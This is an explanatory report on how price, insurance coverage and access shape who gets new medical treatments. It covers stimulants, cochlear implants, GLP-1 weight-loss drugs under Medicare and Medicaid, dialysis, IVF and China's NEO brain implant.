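The first effective HIV drug combinations, which doctors began prescribing in 1996, had harsh side effects that added to the inequality caused by price. *Medical Innovation and Health Disparities* (Hamilton, Hincapié and colleagues, 2022) modelled how American men with HIV weighed their health against their ability to work. It found that better-educated men gained more from the new treatment over their lifetimes, partly because side effects interfered with work. Later drugs had milder side effects, and manufacturers combined several drugs into one daily pill. Goldman and Lakdawalla expect this kind of simplification to narrow gaps.

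### Prescription stimulants

US law restricts access to prescription stimulants even though generic versions are cheap. Ritalin, the brand name of methylphenidate, has been on sale since the 1950s, and generic copies of Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts, since 2002. A month's supply of either as a generic usually costs an American tens of dollars or less. But because the drugs can be addictive, patients need a diagnosis and a new prescription for each supply, and the US Drug Enforcement Administration limits how much manufacturers may produce each year. In 2022 the country began to run short of Adderall.

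ADHD diagnoses are more common among poor American children than better-off ones. In surveys for 2020–2022 by the US National Center for Health Statistics, about 15% of children in families below the poverty line had ever been diagnosed, compared with 10% in families with incomes at least twice the poverty line. The figures were 14% for children with public insurance, 10% for those with private insurance and 6% for those with none. Poor children may have more symptoms, but the low figure for uninsured children suggests that diagnosis also depends on access to a doctor.

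Richer families seem more likely to use stimulants specifically for schoolwork. *Medical Adaptation to Academic Pressure* (King, Jennings and Fletcher, 2014) analysed most US stimulant prescriptions. Teenagers were about 30% more likely to fill a prescription during the school year than in summer. Children from better-off families were more likely than others to take stimulants only in term time, even when they saw the same doctors. The pattern was stronger in states that put more pressure on schools to raise test scores.

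Some adults get prescription stimulants without a diagnosis. Compton and colleagues (2018) estimated from a national survey that 6.6% of American adults had used a prescription stimulant in the past year. About a third of these users had misused it, for example by taking someone else's pills. More than half of those who misused stimulants said they mainly wanted to be more alert or to concentrate. More than half had got them free from friends or relatives, so knowing someone who will share pills can substitute for getting a prescription.

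Prescription stimulants have only a small cognitive benefit for healthy adults. Roberts and colleagues (2020) pooled trials of single doses and found that methylphenidate improved performance on mental tests by about 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 58th percentile. Its effect was larger for recall and sustained attention. Modafinil improved performance by about 0.1 standard deviations, and amphetamine had no clear effect.

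Stimulants may not help healthy people solve harder problems. Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy adults methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo on separate occasions, and asked them to choose the most valuable set of items that fitted within a weight limit. On the drugs, people spent longer and tried more combinations, but their solutions were worse on average. Unequal access to these drugs is therefore unlikely to give healthy rich people much of a mental advantage, although going without treatment can matter a great deal to someone with ADHD.

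### Cochlear implants

A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical pulses and sends them to the hearing nerve through electrodes in the inner ear. It is a useful precedent for brain implants because it has been sold in the United States since the mid-1980s. In *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* (2026), Mavrych, Bolgova and colleagues call it the most successful device for restoring a sense.

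Cochlear implants are still expensive after four decades. In 2011 Medicare, the US public insurer for older and disabled people, paid hospitals $31,060 for the device and surgery (Sorkin, 2013, *Cochlear implantation in the world's largest medical device market*). In 2024 the average cost in a hospital outpatient department was $31,851, based on Medicare prices (Ali, Salib and colleagues, 2025, *Examining Medicare Reimbursement Differences for Cochlear Implant Surgery*). The two figures may not cover exactly the same items, but if they do, the price fell by about a quarter after inflation over those 13 years. By comparison, the price of a year of HIV drugs fell by 97% almost at once.

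Patients can pay more for a treatment even when its total price is lower. In 2024 the average Medicare patient paid $1,871 for cochlear implant surgery in a hospital but $5,891 in a separate surgery centre, where the total price was lower. Americans without insurance face a bill of $40,000 to $60,000, as Suazo-Díaz, Aedo-Sanchez and colleagues (2025) report in *Equitable access to cochlear implants*. Speech therapy, hearing rehabilitation and long-term check-ups add to the cost.

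Sorkin estimated that about 50% of eligible American children had a cochlear implant, compared with about 90% in Flanders and the United Kingdom. Fewer than 5% of eligible American adults had one. Nine years later, Rauterkus, Maxwell and colleagues (2022), in *Conversations in Cochlear Implantation*, still put the American figures at 50% of children and less than 10% of adults. These estimates draw on earlier work, so they may not reflect recent progress. Regulators have also widened eligibility, for example by including people who are deaf in one ear from 2019. A larger pool of candidates can lower the percentage even when surgeons perform more operations.

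Use of cochlear implants is low partly because many candidates never hear about the option from a doctor. In one survey that Sorkin cites, 70 ear, nose and throat doctors had referred only 3% of their patients with moderate to profound hearing loss in both ears for an implant assessment, though not all of these patients would have qualified. Sorkin led an organisation that promotes cochlear implants, but later studies also point to referral as a serious obstacle. Reluctance to wear a hearing device doesn't explain the low use, because about 90% of Americans with profound hearing loss use hearing aids. Some people don't want an implant because they regard deafness as part of their identity and sign language as their own language, so the highest use to expect is somewhat below 100% of eligible people.

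Children have an advantage over adults because hospitals routinely test newborns for hearing loss, and adults have no equivalent routine test. Congress funded state screening programmes in 1999, and the share of American babies screened within a month of birth rose from an estimated 7.5% in 1997 to 97% in 2007.

Children also have better insurance. Medicaid, the public insurer for people on low incomes, pays for an implant in one ear for eligible children in every state, but more than a third of states don't cover implants for adults. Low payments to hospitals can make even this coverage hard to use. In 2011, Medicaid in seven states paid hospitals less than $10,000 for the device and surgery, under a third of the Medicare rate. Some hospitals closed their children's programmes because of the losses. Clinicians told Sorkin privately that hospitals had instructed them to make Medicaid patients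 wait, although no published study confirms how common this was.

A family can also get the implant but not enough of the follow-up care that makes it useful. Specialists have to program the implant for each user and help them learn to interpret its signals. Medicare and Medicaid typically pay poorly for therapy, and Colorado's Medicaid programme limited children to 20 sessions a year, which may be too few in the first year or two.

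Free care does not remove all of these barriers. In the United Kingdom, the National Health Service pays for the assessment, device and operation. Swords, Ghedia and colleagues (2024), in *Socioeconomic and ethnic disparities associated with access to cochlear implantation*, examined the records of 6,171 adults at 36 British hospitals who had no implant and whose hearing tests in the second half of 2021 met the threshold for assessment. Staff had told 35.7% that they might be eligible and had referred only 9.7%. Some of those not referred may have declined or been too ill for surgery, but nearly two thirds of the 6,171 had no recorded discussion of their eligibility.

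In England, people in several less deprived groups had about twice the odds of being referred compared with people in the most deprived tenth of areas, after adjustment for age, health and hospital. If 6% of the most deprived group were referred, twice the odds would mean about 11%. The differences were clearest in the fourth, fifth, sixth and eighth tenths and less clear in the two least deprived, so referral did not simply rise with affluence. Londoners, men and older people also had lower odds of referral. The study included only people who had already reached a hospital hearing clinic, so it would miss any inequality in getting that far.

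In poorer countries, the price of the device and a shortage of specialists matter more. Suazo-Díaz and colleagues cite World Health Organization figures that fewer than 3% of people who could benefit from an implant in low- and middle-income countries receive one, and they put the share in low-income countries below 1%.

### Deep brain stimulation

In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon places electrodes deep in the brain and connects them to a pulse generator, usually in the chest. American regulators first approved it in 1997, for tremor. Mavrych and colleagues list Parkinson's disease, essential tremor, the movement disorder dystonia, severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and epilepsy among its approved uses. The full procedure typically costs tens of thousands of dollars in the United States, and its price has not fallen nearly as much as that of HIV drugs.

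The spending also continues after the operation, because a specialist has to adjust the stimulation over several visits and surgeons have to replace non-rechargeable generators every few years. Patients need a hospital with an experienced team, which is often far from home. Mavrych and colleagues note that access still differs by location and socioeconomic position, though they give no rates. Newer systems read brain signals and adjust the stimulation automatically, which improves precision and could eventually save some clinic visits, but they still require brain surgery.

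### Why copies get cheap and operations do not

A simple formula for the cost of treating one patient helps to explain the difference:

cost = m + w × h

Here m is the cost of making the drug or device, w is the hourly cost of skilled staff and h is the number of hours they spend on each patient. For a generic pill, m is a few cents and h covers a few short appointments. A company with a patent can charge far more than m, but once other companies can copy the molecule, competition pushes the price towards m.

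Patents also put a rough limit on how long high prices last. In the United States, Lipitor was sold for about 14 years before it faced generic competition, and GLP-1 weight-loss drugs are still in that period. Poorer countries got cheap HIV drugs much sooner because Indian companies could copy them before the patents ended elsewhere.

An implant requires staff time for surgery, programming and months or years of therapy, and these hours don't fall when a patent expires. Hospital wages also tend to rise with incomes in the rest of the economy, because hospitals compete for staff, so each hour of care usually becomes more expensive over time. A better device could even require more hours if it needs more careful fitting.

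Labour explains only part of the price of a cochlear implant. Families who travel to India for one still pay $21,000 to $30,000, including travel and the device, although Indian surgeons earn far less than American ones. A few manufacturers dominate the market, and a rival needs years of trials and regulatory approval before it can sell a similar product. Large buyers can sometimes force down the price of the device without any change in the surgery. In December 2024 a national bulk purchase in China cut the price of an implant set from more than 200,000 yuan to about 50,000 (roughly $7,000).

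Surgery can also become cheaper if a hospital reorganises the work. The Aravind eye hospitals in India made cataract surgery affordable for poor patients by producing their own low-cost lenses and having trained assistants do most of the preparation, so each surgeon could operate on many more people. But cataract surgery is short and needs only a local anaesthetic and little follow-up. Cochlear implantation usually needs a general anaesthetic and long rehabilitation, and deep brain stimulation needs a neurosurgical team, so hospitals would find it harder to save as much skilled staff time on either.

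## How does insurance coverage decide who gets a new treatment?

Few people can pay for a $30,000 implant, or a $1,000-a-month drug they may need for life, out of their own income. Whether insurers cover such treatments largely determines how many people use them and how rich those people are. Coverage is one of several decisions that affect whether a treatment reaches patients after a regulator approves it.

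### From approval to the patient's bill

| Stage | Who decides in the United States | How it can stall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The FDA approves a product only for stated uses, and insurers may refuse to pay for others |
| Coverage | Medicare, state Medicaid programmes and private insurers | The insurer considers the treatment unnecessary or unproven, or a law forbids payment |
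| Billing code | Mainly the American Medical Association and Medicare | Without a specific code, hospital staff have to argue for each claim |
| Payment rate | The insurer, sometimes after negotiation | The rate is below the hospital's costs, so few hospitals offer the treatment |
| Patient's share | The insurer, within legal limits | The patient can't afford the remaining charge |

After the FDA decides whether a treatment is safe and effective, Medicare decides whether it is "reasonable and necessary" for diagnosing or treating an illness or injury, and that decision can come years later. Sexton and colleagues (2023) followed 64 new medical technologies that the FDA authorised from 2016 to 2019 and that had no existing route to Medicare payment. Only 44% had obtained even nominal coverage, and the median wait was 5.7 years.

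New procedures often start with a temporary billing code, which lets a hospital record what it did but has no national payment rate. Drugs are rarely delayed at this stage because every package carries its own code. Even when insurance covers a treatment, a low payment rate can keep patients from getting it, as happened with cochlear implants in some state Medicaid programmes.

The patient's share can be a copayment (a fixed charge for each prescription or visit), a percentage of the price, or all costs up to a yearly threshold. Coverage also limits the total a patient pays. KFF's *What to Know About the BALANCE Model for GLP-1s* (2026), a briefing from an American health research organisation, gives a limit of $2,100 in 2026 for people in Part D, Medicare's drug benefit. Spending on drugs that Part D doesn't cover has no limit.

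### Why insurers exclude elective treatments

Insurers define "medically necessary" differently, but most require that the patient has a diagnosis, that good evidence shows the treatment works for it, and that no equally effective option costs less. They also exclude care that is mainly for convenience or appearance.

Surgeons call an operation elective if they can schedule it in advance, and insurers pay for many of these, such as hip replacements. The treatments that insurers exclude are elective in a different sense, because the insurer sees the patient's reason for wanting them as a preference. Since 1998, American law has required health plans that cover mastectomies to pay for breast reconstruction afterwards, but the same plans normally don't pay for implants for a healthy woman who wants larger breasts.

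One argument for this rule is economic. Insurance spreads the cost of events people can't predict and don't choose. If a plan covers something people choose, those who intend to use it have a reason to join, and premiums rise for everyone else. Demand may also be very high, and a doctor can't easily check how much a patient benefits from looking or feeling better.

Medicare Part D's exclusions don't follow a consistent definition of disease. It excludes drugs for weight loss, fertility, hair growth and erectile dysfunction. The American Medical Association has recognised obesity as a disease since 2013, but the law still excludes weight-loss drugs.

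### Weight-loss drugs in Denmark

GLP-1 drugs imitate a gut hormone that reduces appetite and blood sugar. Novo Nordisk sells semaglutide as Ozempic for diabetes and as Wegovy for weight loss, and Eli Lilly sells tirzepatide as Mounjaro and Zepbound. People often regain weight when they stop taking these drugs, so the cost continues for as long as they want the benefit.

Denmark has generous public health care, but people who take Wegovy for weight loss have to buy it themselves. The limit of about €600 a year on what Danes pay for most prescription medicines does not cover it. Wegovy cost about €80 a week in 2023. A year at that price comes to at least 16% of disposable income for a single person in the poorest quarter of the population, and less than 9% for one in the richest quarter.

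Hasselbalch and colleagues (2025), in *Association between socioeconomic factors and semaglutide use for weight loss*, matched prescription and income records for 4.5 million Danish adults without diabetes. In 2023, 1.3% of the poorest quarter collected at least one semaglutide prescription, compared with 1.9% of the next quarter, 2.7% of the third and 3.6% of the richest. Yet 26% of the poorest quarter had obesity, compared with 13% of the richest.

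The gap is much larger when use is measured relative to need. The poorest quarter had about 5 users for every 100 people with obesity, and the richest had about 28. The comparison is rough because the weight data come from a separate sample of 36,391 people who joined a study in 2014–2019, and because some users were below the obesity threshold.

Price is a more likely explanation for the gap than better knowledge among richer people, since within every income group the most educated Danes were less likely than others to use the drug. The gap was also smaller for GLP-1 drugs for diabetes, which the state subsidises. An earlier Danish study cited by Hasselbalch and colleagues found that 11.4% of diabetic patients in the highest income group used them, compared with 9.5% in the lowest. That is a ratio of 1.2, compared with 2.8 for the unsubsidised use, although the patients and years differed.

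A 2024 KFF poll found that similar shares of US adults across income groups had taken GLP-1 drugs. But the poll combined use for weight loss with use for diabetes. Most insurers cover the drugs for diabetes, which is more common among poorer people, so the combined figures could have hidden an income gradient like the Danish one.

### The Medicare exclusion

In a Gallup survey reported by HealthDay (2026), 11% of US adults were taking GLP-1 drugs for weight loss in 2026, up from 3% in 2024, despite list prices above $1,000 a month. Many users pay less than the list price by buying directly for cash.

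Medicare has never been allowed to cover drugs for weight loss under Part D. In March 2024, the FDA approved Wegovy for reducing heart attacks and strokes in people with heart disease and excess weight. Part D plans could then cover Wegovy if it was prescribed for that purpose. KFF estimated that this made the drug potentially available to just over one in four of the 13.7 million people on Medicare with a diagnosis of obesity or overweight. Zepbound followed in December 2024, when the FDA approved it for sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep.

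Few plans used the new freedom. Shin and Chen (2026), in *Persistence and geographic availability of Medicare Part D coverage*, checked every plan's list of covered drugs. Among Medicare Advantage plans, which combine medical and drug insurance, 1.1% listed Wegovy or Zepbound in 2024, 1.9% in 2025 and 0.9% in 2026. No stand-alone drug plan listed either drug. Only 19% of the plans that listed one in 2025 still did in 2026.

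The plans that did list them were also harder to find where heart disease was most common. In 2025, such plans were available in 24% of the counties with the least heart disease, but in only 7% of those with the most.

Insurers might have feared attracting expensive patients, but Shin and Chen found little sign that coverage did so. Compared with contracts that never covered the drugs, contracts that introduced coverage in 2024 did not gain members or a higher share of members with diabetes or heart disease. Another possible reason is a 2025 reform that made plans pay more of the cost of expensive drugs, but the study could not test this.

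### What happened when states stopped paying

Medicaid programmes have to cover nearly all approved drugs from participating manufacturers, but federal law lets each state decide whether to cover drugs for weight loss. In October 2025, 16 of the 51 programmes (the 50 states and the District of Columbia) covered GLP-1 drugs for obesity. That number fell to 13 by January 2026, and Massachusetts ended its coverage in July.

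*Medicaid Coverage Withdrawal and Dispensing of Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists for Obesity* (Nyambod, Msemakweli and Onesphore, 2026) examines the first five states to withdraw this coverage. North Carolina suspended coverage on 1 October 2025 because of a funding shortfall and restored it ten weeks later. The other four ended coverage on 1 January 2026. The table shows prescriptions per 1,000 enrollees in the last quarter with coverage and the first quarter without it.

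| State | With coverage | Without coverage | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pennsylvania | 47.5 | 2.1 | −96% |
| North Carolina | 35.9 | 4.1 | −89% |
| New Hampshire | 33.8 | 4.0 | −88% |
| California | 45.0 | 11.4 | −75% |
| South Carolina | 3.8 | 1.5 | −61% |

Nyambod and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design to account for other possible causes of the drop in prescriptions, such as a shortage or incomplete reporting. They compared the change in the five states with the change over the same period in the 12 states that kept paying. Relative to those 12 states, prescriptions fell by 84.7% (95% confidence interval 64.5% to 93.4%).

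As a second check, the study examined prescriptions for the same drugs sold under other brand names for diabetes, which every state covered. Those prescriptions fell by 3.2%, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. Older weight-loss drugs replaced less than a tenth of the lost prescriptions.

The numbers are state totals, so they don't separate patients who stopped treatment from those who found another way to pay. Data for early 2026 were also still incomplete, but North Carolina's drop was about as large and came in a fully reported quarter. Paying privately would be hard for most people on Medicaid. In California, a single adult can qualify with an income up to about $22,000 a year, and even a cash price of $300 a month would take about a sixth of that.

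Prescriptions didn't recover immediately when North Carolina restored coverage. In the first full quarter afterwards, they were 20.1 per 1,000 people, a little over half the earlier level. Michigan made a gentler cut in January 2026, limiting new coverage to people with severe obesity but honouring existing approvals for up to six months. Prescriptions there fell by 24%.

The five states saved money by withdrawing coverage. Before manufacturers' rebates, their Medicaid programmes paid $911 million for these drugs in the last quarter with coverage and $172 million in the next. Nearly all of the lost prescriptions had gone to people on low incomes.

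### The Medicare bridge

In July 2026 Medicare began covering drugs for weight loss without a change in the law, because the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, used its authority to test new ways of paying. Its Medicare GLP-1 Bridge covers Wegovy, Zepbound and a newer pill, Foundayo, until the end of 2027. Manufacturers accept a net price of $245 a month, of which the patient pays $50. According to CMS's *Medicare GLP-1 Bridge*, private drug plans take on no risk because a single contractor handles approvals and payments.

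To qualify, patients need a body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of at least 35, or a lower BMI and certain other conditions. KFF's *Nearly Four Million Medicare Beneficiaries Met the Eligibility Criteria in 2023* (2026) estimates that 9.7 million people in Part D met these criteria. But 5.9 million of them already had a prescription for a GLP-1 drug or had another diagnosis for which Part D may cover one, such as type 2 diabetes or sleep apnoea. CMS excludes these people from the Bridge to keep their costs in Part D, leaving 3.8 million eligible.

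The exclusion makes sense for diabetes, because most plans cover the diabetes brands, but it works badly for sleep apnoea, because hardly any plans list Zepbound. *The Medicare GLP-1 Discount Has One Big Catch* (Fortiér, 2026) describes a retired professor with a BMI of 42, a history of heart surgery and severe sleep apnoea. He couldn't afford Zepbound at $750 a month, and the Bridge rejected him. The letter didn't include a reason, but he thinks it was the sleep apnoea. If he is right, the diagnosis that was supposed to help him get Zepbound through a plan disqualified him from the Bridge.

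The $50 monthly charge is also hard on the poor because Medicare's extra help for people on low incomes doesn't apply to the Bridge. That help normally reduces the copayment for a brand-name drug to about $13 or less. Nor do Bridge copayments count towards the yearly limit on drug spending. A year of treatment costs $600, nearly 4% of the income of a single person at the poverty line.

Early demand was strong. Within two months, 600,000 people had signed up, according to Reuters' *600,000 seniors have signed up for obesity drugs under new Medicare program* (2026). That is about 16% of those KFF estimated to be eligible. CMS has not published comparable figures on the incomes of the people who signed up.

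It isn't clear who will pay for the drugs after 2027. CMS had planned to move patients into a longer programme called BALANCE, in which private drug plans could choose to cover the drugs. The programme needed plans that together held 80% of enrolment to join, but too few applied.

### What the drug is worth, and to whom

A lower price can make a treatment good value but still leave its benefits unequal. *The Conventional Cost‐Effectiveness and Distributional Cost‐Effectiveness of Semaglutide* (Kulkarni, Hutton and colleagues, 2026) modelled both value for money and the distribution of benefits for Medicare patients aged 65 to 70 with heart disease and a BMI of at least 35. It compared semaglutide at $245 a month with stomach-reduction surgery costing about $28,000 and with no treatment.

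The model measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. Compared with no treatment, semaglutide cost about $7,300 for each QALY gained, far below the study's $100,000 threshold for good value. Surgery produced slightly more QALYs than semaglutide at a higher cost, with each extra QALY costing $53,700. At semaglutide's earlier net price of about $650 a month, surgery would have been cheaper as well as more effective.

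A distributional analysis also considers who gains. The study compared Black and White patients, not income groups, so it bears only indirectly on the gap between rich and poor. It first converts each group's costs into health at $100,000 per QALY and subtracts them from the QALYs gained. It then combines the groups into one number:

EDE = [(1/n) × Σ hᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε))

Here hᵢ is the net health of person i's group, n is the number of people, and ε measures how much the decision-maker dislikes inequality. EDE, the "equally distributed equivalent", is the level of health that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. When ε is zero, EDE is the simple average. Larger values of ε give more weight to the group with worse health.

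After accounting for costs, Black patients benefited slightly more from semaglutide (7.02 QALYs, against 6.96 with surgery), while White patients benefited more from surgery (8.24, against 8.13 with semaglutide). White patients made up about 86% of the modelled group, so surgery was the better choice overall unless ε, the measure of aversion to inequality, was at least 14.7. The study assumed a range of 0.5 to 3, but it cites a recent American survey with a median of 12, so the choice is closer than the assumed range suggests.

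In the model, the gap in quality-adjusted life years between White and Black patients was 1.19 with no treatment, 1.23 with semaglutide and 1.35 with surgery, so neither treatment narrowed it. The model assumed that everyone could get either treatment. In practice, unequal access could easily matter more than these small differences between treatments.

### Dialysis and IVF

Dialysis is the clearest American case of coverage changing who got an expensive treatment. By the early 1960s, a machine could keep people with failed kidneys alive, but a year of treatment cost more than most families earned. In Seattle, a committee of mostly laypeople chose among medically suitable patients, partly by their income, education and work record.

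In October 1972 Congress extended Medicare to nearly everyone with permanent kidney failure, whatever their age, and payments began the following July. About 10,000 Americans were on dialysis when the programme started, and more than 500,000 are today. Evans, Blagg and Bryan (1981) compared patients before and after the change. In 1967 about three quarters were men and about 90% were White. By 1978 about half were women, about a third were Black, and patients were older and less educated.

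These are only stand-ins for income, because good income figures are lacking. Doctors had also become willing to treat older and sicker people, which would have changed the mix of patients anyway. But few of the new patients could have paid for their own treatment.

Dialysis spread even though it takes many hours of staff time. A federal law extended coverage to almost everyone with kidney failure at once, and Medicare then paid a set amount per session, enough for companies to open thousands of clinics. Medicare covers 80% of the bill, and Medicaid often pays the rest for poor patients. Access to kidney transplants, which usually give better results, is still unequal because poorer patients are less likely to get on the waiting list.

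Coverage of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) has been more limited. In the United States, one cycle commonly costs around $20,000 including drugs, and many patients need more than one. About fifteen states require some private insurers to pay for it. Jain, Harlow and Hornstein (2002) found 3.35 IVF procedures for every 1,000 women of reproductive age in states that required full coverage, compared with 1.21 in states that required none. States that require coverage also tend to be richer and to have older mothers, so the laws may not explain the whole difference.

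Most of the additional patients were not poor. Bitler and Schmidt (2012) compared use of treatment before and after states introduced mandates and found that it rose mainly among older, more educated women. In Massachusetts, which has required broad coverage since 1987, Jain and Hornstein (2005) surveyed patients at a large fertility clinic. Most had household incomes above $100,000, compared with less than a fifth of households in the state.

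This is partly because the mandates apply to private insurance, while Medicaid rarely pays for IVF. Federal law also exempts employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly, as most large employers do.

In Sweden, where public insurance includes poorer people, covering IVF reduced the income gap in who starts it, whereas the American mandates mostly helped people who already had good insurance. Bögl and colleagues (2024) found in Swedish records that the rate at which couples started IVF fell by half when public insurance did not cover it, with a larger drop at lower incomes.

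### Why covered patients still go without

Few people may use a drug covered by Medicaid while it is new, but use can then grow quickly. Nyambod and colleagues cite a study from 2022–2024, when GLP-1 drugs for obesity were still new, in which fewer than 5% of eligible people used them even in states that covered them. This supports some researchers' objection that coverage alone achieves little. But in California, New Hampshire and Pennsylvania, prescriptions rose sixfold to ninefold from early 2024 to the last quarter with coverage.

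Insurers can also limit use of a drug they cover by requiring prior authorisation, which means a doctor has to get the insurer's approval before it will pay. *Coverage and Prior Authorization Policies for Semaglutide and Tirzepatide* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined Medicare plans' coverage of the diabetes versions of these drugs. By late 2024, more than 90% of plans, weighted by enrolment, covered each drug, but the share of covering plans that required prior authorisation had risen from under 25% to about 83% in a year.

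Liu and colleagues suggest that the paperwork could widen income gaps if clinics in poor areas have fewer staff to handle it, but they had no patient data to test this. The Bridge also requires prior authorisation. Family doctors get an answer within 72 hours and can resubmit after a refusal, but a patient who switches drugs needs a new approval (Solis, 2026).

People also have to know that coverage exists. Five months after the Bridge opened, nearly three quarters of older Americans were unaware of it, according to an obesity-care advocacy network's survey reported in *Most seniors still don't know about Medicare's GLP-1 pilot, survey finds* (LaPointe, 2026). Others don't want the drugs, mostly for reasons other than cost. In an Axios/Ipsos poll (Axios, 2026), only 16% of people with little or no interest in them cited cost, while about half preferred diet and exercise and 38% worried about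 side effects.

Small differences between richer and poorer patients at each step of getting a treatment can add up to a large difference in who receives it. Suppose a patient has to find a doctor who will prescribe the drug, get the insurer's approval, find a pharmacy or hospital that will supply it, and afford the copayment. If 90% of richer patients and 80% of poorer patients get past each step, 66% of richer patients end up with the drug, compared with 41% of poorer patients.

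Even a public system that accepts a treatment as good value may ration it. *Pharmacological Privilege* (Brennan-Davies and Lakey, 2025) describes how England's advisory body recommended tirzepatide for an estimated 3.4 million people. The first stage of the rollout was open to fewer than 250,000 people, who needed a BMI above 40 and at least four related conditions. Anyone else who wanted the drug had to wait or pay a private clinic.

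Coverage therefore doesn't guarantee use, but the Medicaid withdrawals suggest that very few poor people get an expensive drug without it.

### Enhancement of healthy people

Under the medical-necessity rule, a healthy person who wants a better memory would pay the full price even if the product were safe, effective and approved. The Danish figures roughly suggest that, in the early years of a popular product costing a few thousand euros a year, people in the richest quarter might be about three times as likely to use it as people in the poorest.

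Companies have a strong reason to look for a medical use first. Wegovy became eligible for Medicare payment when it was approved for heart disease, and a memory drug could become eligible if it were approved for mild cognitive impairment. Doctors might then extend the diagnosis to people with milder and milder symptoms. That would reduce what many users pay, though probably first for those with good access to a doctor.

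Employers could pay for enhancement without requiring proof of medical need. Many large American companies already cover IVF or egg freezing to attract staff, and they would have a more direct interest in something that made those staff more productive. That would spread enhancement beyond the rich, but mainly to people with good jobs.

A government could also choose to pay, as Congress did for dialysis and CMS has done temporarily for weight-loss drugs. But both programmes treat illness, and several states still stopped covering obesity drugs when budgets tightened. An enhancement for healthy people would be easier to cut, especially if it needed continuing payments to keep working.

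## How close are brain implants, and who would pay for them?

In July 2026, surgeons at Huashan Hospital in Shanghai performed the first commercial implantation of a device that lets a paralysed person grasp objects by thinking about it. The patient had lost the ability to grip in a car accident ten years earlier, according to China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026). The Shanghai company Neuracle makes the device, called Neural Electronic Opportunity (NEO). By early November, 12 people had received a NEO outside a trial, according to 第一财经's *上海首例NEO脑机接口植入患者术后两周年，他的生活有了哪些变化？* (2026).

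Implanted brain-computer interfaces are still extremely rare. *上海开出脑机接口首张处方，花40万在大脑里装个“芯片”* (丁, 2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine *Caijing*, cites an estimate that about 110 people worldwide had one in May 2026. By comparison, more than a million people have a cochlear implant.

### From electrode to command

When people try to move a hand, electrical activity changes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. This still happens after a spinal injury has cut the route to the muscles. NEO uses that activity to work a glove:

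1. Electrodes between the skull and the dura, the brain's tough outer covering, pick up the combined signals of many brain cells.
2. A coin-sized unit set into the skull sends the signals wirelessly to equipment outside the body. It also receives its power wirelessly, so it has no battery to replace.
3. A program called a decoder works out whether the patient is trying to grasp or let go.
4. An air-powered glove closes or opens the patient's hand.
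5. The patient sees and feels the result, and learns to produce clearer signals.

Moving a cursor takes a more complicated decoder, because it has to find a speed and direction many times a second. A simple version is

v(t) = A·v(t−1) + B·x(t)

where v(t) is the cursor's velocity at time t and x(t) is the list of signal strengths from the electrodes. The weights B convert brain signals into movement, and A carries over some of the previous velocity so that the cursor doesn't jitter. To calibrate the decoder, engineers ask the patient to imagine known movements and find the A and B that best reproduce them. The weights differ from person to person and go out of date as the signals change, so calibration is never entirely finished.

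Electrodes closer to brain cells give more detailed signals but carry more surgical risk. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, uses a robot to insert flexible threads into the brain. Its American rival Synchron passes a mesh tube through the jugular vein and records through the wall of a blood vessel in the brain, which avoids opening the skull.

Some experimental implants decode speech. Card and colleagues (2024) placed 256 electrodes in the brain of a man whose speech had become almost unintelligible because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles. The system turned his attempts to speak into text with 97.5% of the words correct, at about 32 words per minute, compared with around 150 in ordinary conversation.

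NEO's approval was based on a trial of 32 people. 虎嗅网's *全球首例！中国脑机接口落地，370万名脊髓损伤患者迎来新希望* (2026) gives the results from Neuracle's share prospectus. Three months after surgery, all 32 could grasp objects meaningfully better with the system switched on, and many had also improved without the glove. After six months, 68.8% had gained at least six points on a standard 57-point test of arm and hand function. 第一财经 reports that 81.3% had made a meaningful gain after twelve months. The researchers found no adverse events related to the device.

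All the participants received the implant, so the trial can't separate the implant's effect on unaided movement from the effect of training. Huashan's president said patients needed six hours of training a day for more than a month to get clear results. Spontaneous recovery is a less likely explanation, because the participants' condition had been stable for at least six months.

### Would an implant help a healthy person think?

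No published trial seems to have tested whether a brain implant can improve healthy people's thinking. Ethics committees would have trouble justifying brain surgery for someone with nothing to treat.

The most relevant evidence comes from people with epilepsy whose doctors had already placed electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) asked 25 of these patients to memorise lists of words. A computer stimulated one area of the brain only when brain activity suggested the patient was about to forget a word, and recall improved by about 15%. Hampson and colleagues (2018) reported a gain of about 35% in a smaller group, using stimulation patterns modelled on each patient's brain activity. But Jacobs and colleagues (2016) stimulated the memory regions of 49 patients at fixed times and made their memory worse.

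Epilepsy often damages memory, so even in the positive results, the implants may have restored a lost function. These results also come from short laboratory tasks, and nobody knows whether the benefit would last for years or carry over to daily life.

Implants that only read signals, such as NEO's and Neuralink's, give the user another way to control a machine. They aren't designed to improve memory or reasoning, and healthy people already have good ways to control machines. Neuralink reported in 2024 that its first participant had reached 8 bits per second on a test of cursor control, while a typical employee with a mouse managed about 10. That is a remarkable result for a man who can't move his hands, but it gives people who can use a mouse no reason to have surgery.

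### What NEO costs and who pays

China set up billing for brain implants before it had any on the market. In March 2025 the national insurance authority created separate charges for implanting a brain-computer interface (BCI), removing one and fitting a non-surgical one. Hubei was the first province to set prices, which are the most that hospitals may charge. *脑机接口步入民生领域“加速跑” 这些患者将迎来“奇迹”利好*, a report from the state broadcaster's website, 央视网, lists them as 6,552 yuan (about $920) for implantation, 3,139 yuan for removal and 966 yuan for fitting a non-surgical device.

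Hubei's 6,552 yuan fee does not include the device. Chinese policy separates the cost of medical materials from the price of the service, according to *云南省医疗服务价格项目政策解读（第1期）* (云南省医疗保障局, 2026). The difference in price also suggests that the device is excluded, since *40万元临床应用！华山医院完成上市植入式脑机接口手部运动功能代偿系统首方* (张, 2026) puts the full NEO system at about 400,000 yuan ($56,000), roughly 60 times the fee.

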